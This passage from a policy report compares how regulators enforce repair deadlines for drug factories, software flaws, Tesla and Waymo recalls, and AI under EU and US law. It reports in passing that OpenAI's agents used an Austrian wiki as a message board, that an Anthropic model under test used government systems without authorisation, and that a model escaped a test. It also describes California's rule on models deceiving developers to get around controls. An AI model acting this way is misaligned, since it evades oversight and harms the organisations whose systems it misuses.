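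The agency recommended that an independent third party review and certify the production records of every exempted lot. It also asked for triplicate testing of each lot. These checks could catch a bad batch, but they did not require Sun to correct the cause of the problems.

A 2025 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, found that over a dozen years the FDA had granted exemptions like Halol's to more than 20 other factories, nearly all in India. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or ingredients from factories with mould, foul water, dirty laboratories or fraudulent testing. Some of the drugs were recalled just before or after they were exempted.

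The FDA and several former officials told ProPublica that they believed the exempted drugs were safe, and that manufacturers had to do extra quality checks before shipping them. But the agency did not routinely test the drugs once they were on sale or actively track whether they had harmed anyone. ProPublica found complaints of sudden or unexplained health problems among people who took the drugs. The FDA cautioned that the drugs may not have caused these problems, and without further study nobody can say how many people they harmed, if any.

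The FDA also never published a full list of the exemptions. "We felt we didn't have to make it a public thing," Janet Woodcock, a former senior official, told ProPublica. Reporters compiled a list from hundreds of old import notices. US senators have since asked the agency to release a complete list and explain how it defines a shortage. Without that information, doctors could not choose another supplier, and competing manufacturers could not easily see where extra production was most needed.

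FDA investigators returned to Halol in June 2025 and recorded the faults they found in the 19-page *Inspectional Observations* (2025). ProPublica reported that these faults, including dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs, were practically identical to those found 11 years earlier. The FDA kept the ban but continued to exempt some drugs, five by mid-2025, down from 14.

An exemption reduces the cost of delaying repairs. Suppose a banned plant had US sales of $200m a year, and $120m of that came from drugs the FDA then exempted. The ban would cost it $80m in sales each year instead of $200m. Halol alone does not show that exemptions prevent repairs, though, because Sun still lost the US sales of everything else the plant made, and that loss was not enough to get the plant into compliance either.

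Schering-Plough's decree dealt with this problem better. The FDA allowed the company to keep selling 12 medically necessary products, with an expert checking the records of every batch. The company still had to validate the products on schedule, and the FDA could claim 24.6% of their sales if the company was late. Under the same rule, the plant in the example would owe another $29.5m a year, without patients losing access to any drugs. The FDA had this power because Schering-Plough had agreed to it in court.

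A government that suspends an AI model will probably get similar requests for exemptions from hospitals or emergency services that depend on it. It could grant the exemptions, publish a list of them, and take a share of the revenue they bring in until the provider fixes the flaw.

### Comparing the cases

| Company | Repair dates | Outside checks | Later record | Main known costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
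| Schering-Plough | Agreed with the FDA; daily payments for late steps | Experts certified each process | Company reported finishing on time; court ended the decree | $500m, a year's delay to a new drug, $165m to shareholders |
| Genzyme | Agreed with the FDA; daily payments per drug | One firm could certify and then audit | Not shown by the decree | $175m |
| Ranbaxy, then Sun at Mohali | Fixed dates for data controls; Mohali banned until acceptable | Data expert and regular auditor | Reopened in 2017; backdating reported by 2020 | $500m, 27 drug approvals, years of lost sales |
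| Akorn | No court-ordered dates | None ordered by a court | Two plants cited in 2019; company closed in 2023 | A failed merger |
| Sun at Halol | No court-ordered dates; banned until acceptable | Batch checks on exempted drugs | Similar faults 11 years apart | Lost US sales of drugs without an exemption |

Schering-Plough had the most detailed schedule and has the best record in the table, but the schedule may not be the reason. Its problem was mainly how it made drugs, which validation tests directly. Ranbaxy's problem was dishonesty, which is harder to schedule. A company can install a reporting line by day 75, but no one can set a date by which its employees will have stopped falsifying records.

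The cases are also a poor guide to how an average company would respond. The government seeks decrees against the worst offenders, often after years of warnings, so these companies may have been more likely to relapse than others. But companies picked out at their worst are also likely to improve somewhat even under an ordinary warning letter, through regression to the mean. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with similar companies that were not placed under a decree.

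Changes of ownership and leadership make the later records harder to interpret. Three of the five histories involve a takeover, which can raise or lower a plant's compliance. Schering-Plough also changed its chief executive during the work. Richard Kogan was in charge when the company signed the decree in 2002, and Fred Hassan announced the completed steps in 2006. A new chief executive may find it easier to spend heavily on fixing a predecessor's mistakes, regardless of the court's deadlines.

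## Deadlines for software patches and vehicle software recalls

Schering-Plough spent three and a half years on the repairs required by its consent decree. A software company can often write a fix in weeks and send it to every copy of its product within hours, so deadlines for software can be much shorter. But a fix that arrives quickly may still not work. After two large recalls of driving software, the US car safety regulator opened new investigations into whether the fixes had worked.

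### Deadlines for installing patches

A patch is a software change that fixes a security flaw. The vendor writes it, but the people who run the software usually have to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so an unpatched machine may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 to civilian federal agencies. It created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using, with a repair date for each. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise them for missing the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize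 Security Patches Based on Risk*.

CISA replaced this directive with *BOD 26-04* (CISA, 2026) on 10 June 2026. The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have three days to fix flaws that are worst on all four counts, and 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines. The 180 days end on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026).

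Deadlines of a few days were in use before then. On Tuesday 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until Thursday to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites.

CISA (2026) announced that agencies must in some cases also check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already there.

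Organisations take much longer than two weeks to install patches for listed flaws. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. In the latest year, the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully repaired only 26% of listed flaws. The share was 38% the year before, according to the security company Tenable. Heaton also cites an estimate that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is now under two days.

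These figures do not show how many federal agencies met their deadlines, because Verizon studies organisations in general and the directive binds only agencies. Heaton describes the other three-quarters of listed flaws as not patched in time, but "fully repaired" and "repaired on time" are different measures. An organisation that patched 990 of its 1,000 machines within a week would have done well on timeliness but presumably would not count as having fully repaired the flaw.

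The figures also can't show whether listing a flaw speeds up its repair, which would require a comparison with similar unlisted flaws. Even then, organisations might fix listed flaws faster because attackers are using them, regardless of CISA's deadline.

### Google's 90-day rule

CISA sets deadlines for installing patches, while Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets deadlines for vendors to produce them. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the team's private report to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details on day 90.

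The vendor can get 14 more days, but only if it commits to shipping the fix within that time. Even with this extension, publication still follows by day 120 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Google's practice of publishing flaws that vendors haven't patched by the deadline is close to the automatic penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite compared to burning bridges. Of 1,585 flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported between July 2014 and July 2019, 66 had no patch by the final deadline and the team published the details, according to Slashdot's *Google Project Zero*. Without that record, a vendor might doubt that Google would publish, because doing so exposes the vendor's customers as well as embarrassing the vendor.

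| Period | Flaws counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 to February 2015 | 154 fixed | 85% fixed within 90 days |
| July 2014 to July 2019 | 1,585 reported | 4% missed the final deadline |
| 2019 to 2021 | 376 reported | 351 fixed, 14 declined by the vendor, 11 still unfixed |

The last row comes from Schoen (2022), a member of the team, who adds that eight of the 11 unfixed flaws were past their deadline. CyberScoop reported that no vendor exceeded the deadline in 2021, allowing for extensions. Average repair times ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 days for Oracle, though Oracle's figure is based on only seven flaws.

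Google (2015) argued that deadlines appeared to be working, citing the 95% of more recent flaws that vendors had fixed on time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure covers only the 73 flaws that Google's team had reported since 1 October 2014 and that vendors had already fixed when Google wrote in February 2015. It leaves out any flaw reported in October and still unfixed in February, even though such a flaw was well past the 90-day deadline.

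The later figures are more convincing because they start from all the flaws reported, but they still lack a comparison group of vendors that received similar reports without a deadline. Schoen cautioned, in remarks quoted by PortSwigger, that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others because they face publication and because they trust the team's work. Only the first of these reasons is an effect of the deadline.

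Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but not describing the flaw. Willis (2025) calls this a trial. An AI regulator could announce its deadlines in the same way, since the public can follow a deadline without learning how to misuse the model.

### Patches that left the cause in place

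A vendor can meet Google's 90-day deadline with an incomplete patch. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022), Maddie Stone, then a researcher at Project Zero, looked at how often incomplete patches lead to new attacks. By the middle of June that year, defenders had caught attackers using 18 flaws for which no patch yet existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the whole of 2022, Google counted 41 such flaws, of which 17 were variants of previously reported flaws.

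Some vendors had blocked only the route that an earlier attack used, so attackers could still reach the underlying fault by another. The provider in the toxic-gas example made the same mistake. In other cases the original patch worked, but a later change to the software undid it, which is called a regression.

Stone's figure of one half is a share of newly exploited flaws, not of all patches. If vendors had patched 2,000 serious flaws in the preceding few years, nine variants would amount to fewer than one patch in 200. Attackers may also favour variants, because an old patch shows them where to look. There is strong evidence that incomplete fixes cause a large share of the harm from new flaws, but much weaker evidence of how common incomplete fixes are. The evidence also doesn't show whether short deadlines make incomplete fixes more common, since nobody has compared these vendors with others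 that had more time.

Project Zero had already changed its rules to encourage more thorough patches. Before 2020 it could publish as soon as a vendor released a patch, so vendors gained nothing by working quickly. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that the team then began waiting the full 90 days by default, which gave vendors that patched early time to check their work and customers time to install the patch. The team also began adding incomplete fixes to the original report instead of opening a new one, so the vendor did not get another 90 days.

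The 2022 figures suggest that this did not solve the problem, although the rules cover only flaws that Project Zero itself reports. The second change would still be worth copying. If a slightly reworded jailbreak worked again, an AI regulator could reopen the old case, with its expired deadline, so the provider would gain little from a narrow fix.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. Such queries are important for software recalls because a carmaker can update millions of cars remotely and declare the work finished.

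Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside about half, mostly because the cause was unrelated or there was too little data. In the other 467, they found a pattern of Autopilot doing too little to keep drivers attentive. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

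On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, while making clear that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The update made five changes:

- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
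- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two

The optional setting addressed a dangerous confusion. A driver who nudged the steering wheel could switch off the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on, and not realise the car had stopped steering itself. With the setting on, the nudge switches off both, and the driver feels the car slow down.

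NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. By then it had found 20 crashes in cars with the update (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

| Type of crash | In the original investigation | In updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
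| Total | 467 | 20 |

The totals cannot be compared, because they cover different periods and different numbers of cars, but the mix of crashes hardly changed. If the update had fixed only the confusion over steering, the share of accidental switch-offs should have fallen. However, 20 crashes are too few to rule out a real change, and an update that reduced all three types of crash equally would also leave the mix as it was.

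NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes what the agency looked at in the remedy, for which it had set no pass mark. When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. NHTSA put these last points under the heading "remedy permanence". The idea is useful for AI because a provider can loosen a filter as easily as it tightened it.

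The agency also asked why Tesla had left two other safety updates out of the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. It demanded weekly mileage for cars with and without the remedy, which would let it compare crash rates instead of raw counts. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to reply. A late answer could cost it up to $27,168 a day, or about $10m a year, a small sum for a company of Tesla's size.

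Installing the update went well by comparison. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars (90%) by May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). The 2026 edition of the report gives a figure of 2,007,492 (99%). The query into whether the update works appears to be still open at the end of 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

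| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys the software version that causes the fault |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for the fault it has already updated |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin, Texas |
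| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The fault was a regression. Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains that a new method of predicting what other road users would do unintentionally led the software to calculate, in some cases, that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off. The recall update gave staying still priority over getting out of the way. Waymo reported "successful validation" before sending it out but did not describe the tests.

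Waymo's safety committee approved the change on 30 October, and every car had it 18 days later, which was extremely fast by the standards of drug factories.

Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by late 2025, and told NHTSA that five had happened in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the count was 24 by mid-January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the March case.

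The 12 January case shows how a fix can work as intended and still leave the danger. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could hardly have prevented this, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

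Whether this counts as recurrence depends on how the regulator defined the flaw. Waymo's recall described a specific software fault, and Waymo linked 12 citations to it. But Austin had recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. The gap may mean little, since not every violation leads to a citation, or it may mean that some violations had other causes from the start. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent a week before the recall, had defined the problem as passing a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason, so a violation caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer counts as the same flaw.

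Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up and dropped off. A school police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update and its cars now did better than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reported that human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of school bus violations that year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. But it is hard to tell from these totals which group is safer without knowing how many stopped buses each encountered.

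When NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 cars, it said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA found 40 incidents, with 15 in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 25 in the 38 school weeks after it. The rate would have fallen from about 1.7 a week to 0.7, and the rate per mile would probably have fallen further if the cars drove more after the update. In that case, the update would have helped without solving the problem. In December 2025,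 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to settle whether the update helped.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That period of about seven months includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run. How convincing the record is depends on how many school buses the cars met in the other months.

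Waymo has been more willing to restrict its cars on freeways. After problems around construction zones in spring 2026, it limited freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later, according to its recall report to NHTSA. In November it recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final fix this time and kept the cars off freeways. Construction often closes lanes, so this may be a related form of the earlier flaw, though the cause could be new. The restriction gives Waymo a reason to finish the fix, because it loses freeway trips every day until it does.

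### Counting installations or counting harm

Patch deadlines and recall queries measure different things, and a fix can do very well on one and badly on the other.

| Check | Who has to act | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CISA deadline | Agency that runs the software | The patch is installed on time |
| Google's 90-day rule | Vendor | A patch is available by day 90 |
| NHTSA quarterly recall report | Carmaker | Cars have the update |
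| NHTSA recall query | Carmaker | The harm has stopped or become rare |

Measuring how many copies have a fix installed is useful when thousands of organisations have to install it separately, but of little use when one company controls every copy, as most AI providers do. Waymo, which owns all its cars, had installed the fix on every one before it filed its recall.

Counting harm is more informative but slow. NHTSA opened its Tesla query four and a half months after Tesla filed its recall, and its Waymo query almost a year after Waymo finished its update. People have to be put at risk before the count can begin. A held-out test could expose many bad fixes earlier, as NHTSA's test of Tesla's warnings did.

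NHTSA can close an investigation even if incidents have not stopped completely. In 2026 it closed one into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas because reports had fallen sharply after software updates, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). It also closed an investigation into a feature for moving a parked car by remote control because it judged the incidents too rare and too minor to justify more action, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). This approach is sensible for minor faults, but complaints can also fall because owners get used to a problem and stop reporting it.

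Austin's school buses carry cameras that film every vehicle passing a stop arm, so detecting violations did not depend on complaints or on Waymo. Chatbots have no equivalent, since the provider holds the logs of what its model told people, and a user who gets dangerous instructions from the model has no reason to report them.

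## What AI law now requires after a flaw is found

Most AI laws require providers to tell the government about flaws in their models, since providers are usually the first to know. Few laws require much more than that. As of December 2026, EU and US rules set many deadlines for reporting a serious incident, but neither gives the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, a fixed number of days to repair the model.

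The table sorts the main rules by clock. A dash marks a step for which the rule contains no specific duty.

| Rule | Report | Contain | Correct | Verify | Close out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Immediately; at most 15 working days after an order | Same limit, but withdrawal is enough | Only after a substantial modification | – |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No number | No number | – | – |
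| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No number | No number | Re-evaluation, no number | Provider's own final report, 60 days after it resolves the incident |
| European Commission order on a general-purpose model | – | Date set case by case | Date set case by case | Commission may test | Possible before the fix exists |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | – | – | – | – |
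| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | – | – | – | – |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately | "Swift", no number | "Concrete safeguards", no number | – | – |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed repair rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause at once and inform the authorities.

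Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Retraining the model on the first day, for example, might destroy evidence of what went wrong.

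Article 79 of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting a numbered deadline for repair. When a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The FDA gives drug companies the same 15 working days, but only to answer a letter. Three weeks is very little time to retrain a model and test the result, so in practice this is a deadline for containing the risk, though a fast company can meet it with a correction. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can ban or restrict the system.

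The Act requires little proof that a correction worked. The European Commission says that a "substantial modification" may require a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. A fix that is not a substantial modification needs no new assessment, even though a small change can fail as badly as a large one.

None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed their duties (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Article 79 also covers other risky AI systems, but most of the rules that a system could break have been postponed.

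### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission says they also cover the models inside AI agents. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

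A voluntary Code of Practice turns this phrase into numbers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs the Code must report within the following times after becoming aware of an incident:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

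The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs, the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed. Even the first report must list the measures the provider has taken or intends to take, which is the closest equivalent in the Code to a required plan of correction.

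These deadlines apply only to reports. If a model contributes to a death and the provider takes a year to find a correction, the provider can meet every deadline by sending one report within ten days and about a dozen updates over the year. The 60-day period starts only when the provider resolves the incident, and the Code doesn't require anyone else to agree that it is resolved. The Code also sets no deadline for responding when a risk becomes unacceptable. The provider must take suitable steps, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or strengthening its safeguards, and then assess the risk again.

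The deadlines for reporting incidents also start too late for many flaws, because they start only once harm has happened. In the toxic-gas example, the outside researcher warned the provider before anyone was hurt, so the provider would have had no serious incident to report, though it would still have had to reduce the risk. If the discovery undermined the provider's earlier case that the model was safe enough, the provider would also have had to update its safety report within a "reasonable" time and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of finalising it.

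### "Without undue delay" or a number of days

A case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a provider has met a deadline that doesn't set a number of days. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents, which had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Even with the filing date, outsiders would have had to argue about how much delay was "undue". To check the Code's deadlines, they would have needed only the type of incident and two dates.

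A reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts as well as how much time is allowed. The Code counts from when a provider reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Suppose an engineer sees signs of a cyberattack by the company's model on 1 March, and colleagues confirm it on 20 March. Under the Code, the report is due by 6 March. If a law allowed only 72 hours but counted from confirmation, the company could wait until 23 March. Counting from confirmation would also give the company a reason to investigate slowly.

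The case for vaguer wording is that incidents differ, and a company given 15 days may use all of them even if it could have sent a warning on day two. Article 73 combines the two approaches: the provider must report immediately once it has established a likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than a fixed time limit.

A single deadline is harder to set for repairs than for reports, because some repairs take hours and others take weeks. That may be why the drafters used the words "immediately" and "suitable" instead of setting one. A provider can comply by acting quickly, even if it only contains the flaw and doesn't fix it.

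### From an information request to a recall

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, and has had the power to since 2 August 2026. A researcher might tell it, for example, that the toxic-gas chatbot is giving out instructions again.

The European Commission could begin with Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information by a set date. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. The detailed rules for testing are in the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model. Its testers can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. They may get more access than the provider's own staff have.

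The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise engineers could read the testers' prompts and train the model on them, and the test would no longer be held out.

Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When choosing them, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. These rules would probably have counted against Quantic, the consultancy that was already working for Genzyme when it became the company's inspector.

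If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before making such a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

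This resembles Schering-Plough's decree, but the Commission can declare a matter settled based on a promise, whereas the FDA verifies the work first. The implementing regulation partly makes up for this by letting the Commission reopen a closed penalty case if the measures prove ineffective, or if the provider breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information. However, no rule requires anyone to retest the model on a particular date, so a failed correction may be discovered only through another incident.

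The last step is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300m for a provider with a turnover of €10bn, and €15m for one with a turnover of €200m, since 3% would be only €6m. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a provider can't avoid a fine by blocking verification.

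Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. That is the only minimum period the regulation gives the provider for its defence. The Commission sets most other deadlines itself, and can extend one if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons. The duration of a breach affects the size of the fine, but the Act sets no daily rate that would let a provider calculate the cost of another week. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, that period starts when the breach ends.

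In an emergency, such as imminent serious harm to health, the Commission can skip most of these steps. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence and before it opens a case. But it needs a full evaluation before it can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk in the model itself.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. Around the beginning of September 2026, it sent information requests to more than 30 providers, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict,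 withdraw or even recall AI models".

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The companies may have a defence, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recall would not help with a model that escaped from a test and was never on sale.

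### Reporting laws in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

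Most incidents on California's list involve harm that has already happened, such as a death caused by stolen weights or by a model that its developer can no longer control. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deadline for reporting this deception starts even if no one has been hurt.

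California's law sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1m per violation if they don't follow it. If a company promised in its framework to contain any serious flaw within five days, California could enforce that promise, so a cautious company lawyer would probably leave the deadline out.

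New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines rise from $1m for a first violation to $3m for later ones, a small version of the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, and describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

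### The White House demand for immediate remediation

The US government went further than the states on 9 October 2026, at least in its language. Anthropic had just told it that a model under test had used government systems without authorisation. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, responded with a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force said AI companies had to disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and add "concrete safeguards to ensure these failures do not reoccur", and it called this process "not optional".

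The force did not cite a law that made its demand compulsory. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force pointed to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, and that President Trump has called the accord he signed with their chief executives "morally binding". Six developers joined the accord, but the demand applied to every AI company, including those with no agreement. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

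The demand could still have some effect. FDA warning letters are only advisory, but companies take them seriously because of what the agency can do next. The White House task force's leaders include a senior Pentagon official and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Providers also remember the June order against Anthropic. But unlike a company that receives an FDA letter, a company facing the task force's demand can't look up which rule it broke or what steps would get the demand closed.

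"Remediation" is also ambiguous. In its statement, the force told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and any Americans it had harmed, which means cleaning up the damage. A company could do all of that without changing its model. The force separately demanded safeguards against similar incidents, which is closer to correcting the model, but it did not say what counts as similar, set a test or name anyone to check the result.

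Even the word "immediately" is unclear. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the force on 9 October. The force warned companies against "delayed notification" but did not say whether two weeks counted as a delay.

Some of these gaps may close. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Attendees discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. If the government lets the industry write the safety standards through a self-regulatory body, a possibility Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, companies would be drafting their own deadlines.

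### Bills with daily fines

Congress could give such demands legal force. On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create "enforceable safety and security standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Schatz's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Mills reports that the bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

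The bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would leave the standards to the board. A daily fine has to be counted from a set date, so its effect on repairs would depend on whether the board set deadlines for containment and correction or only for reports.

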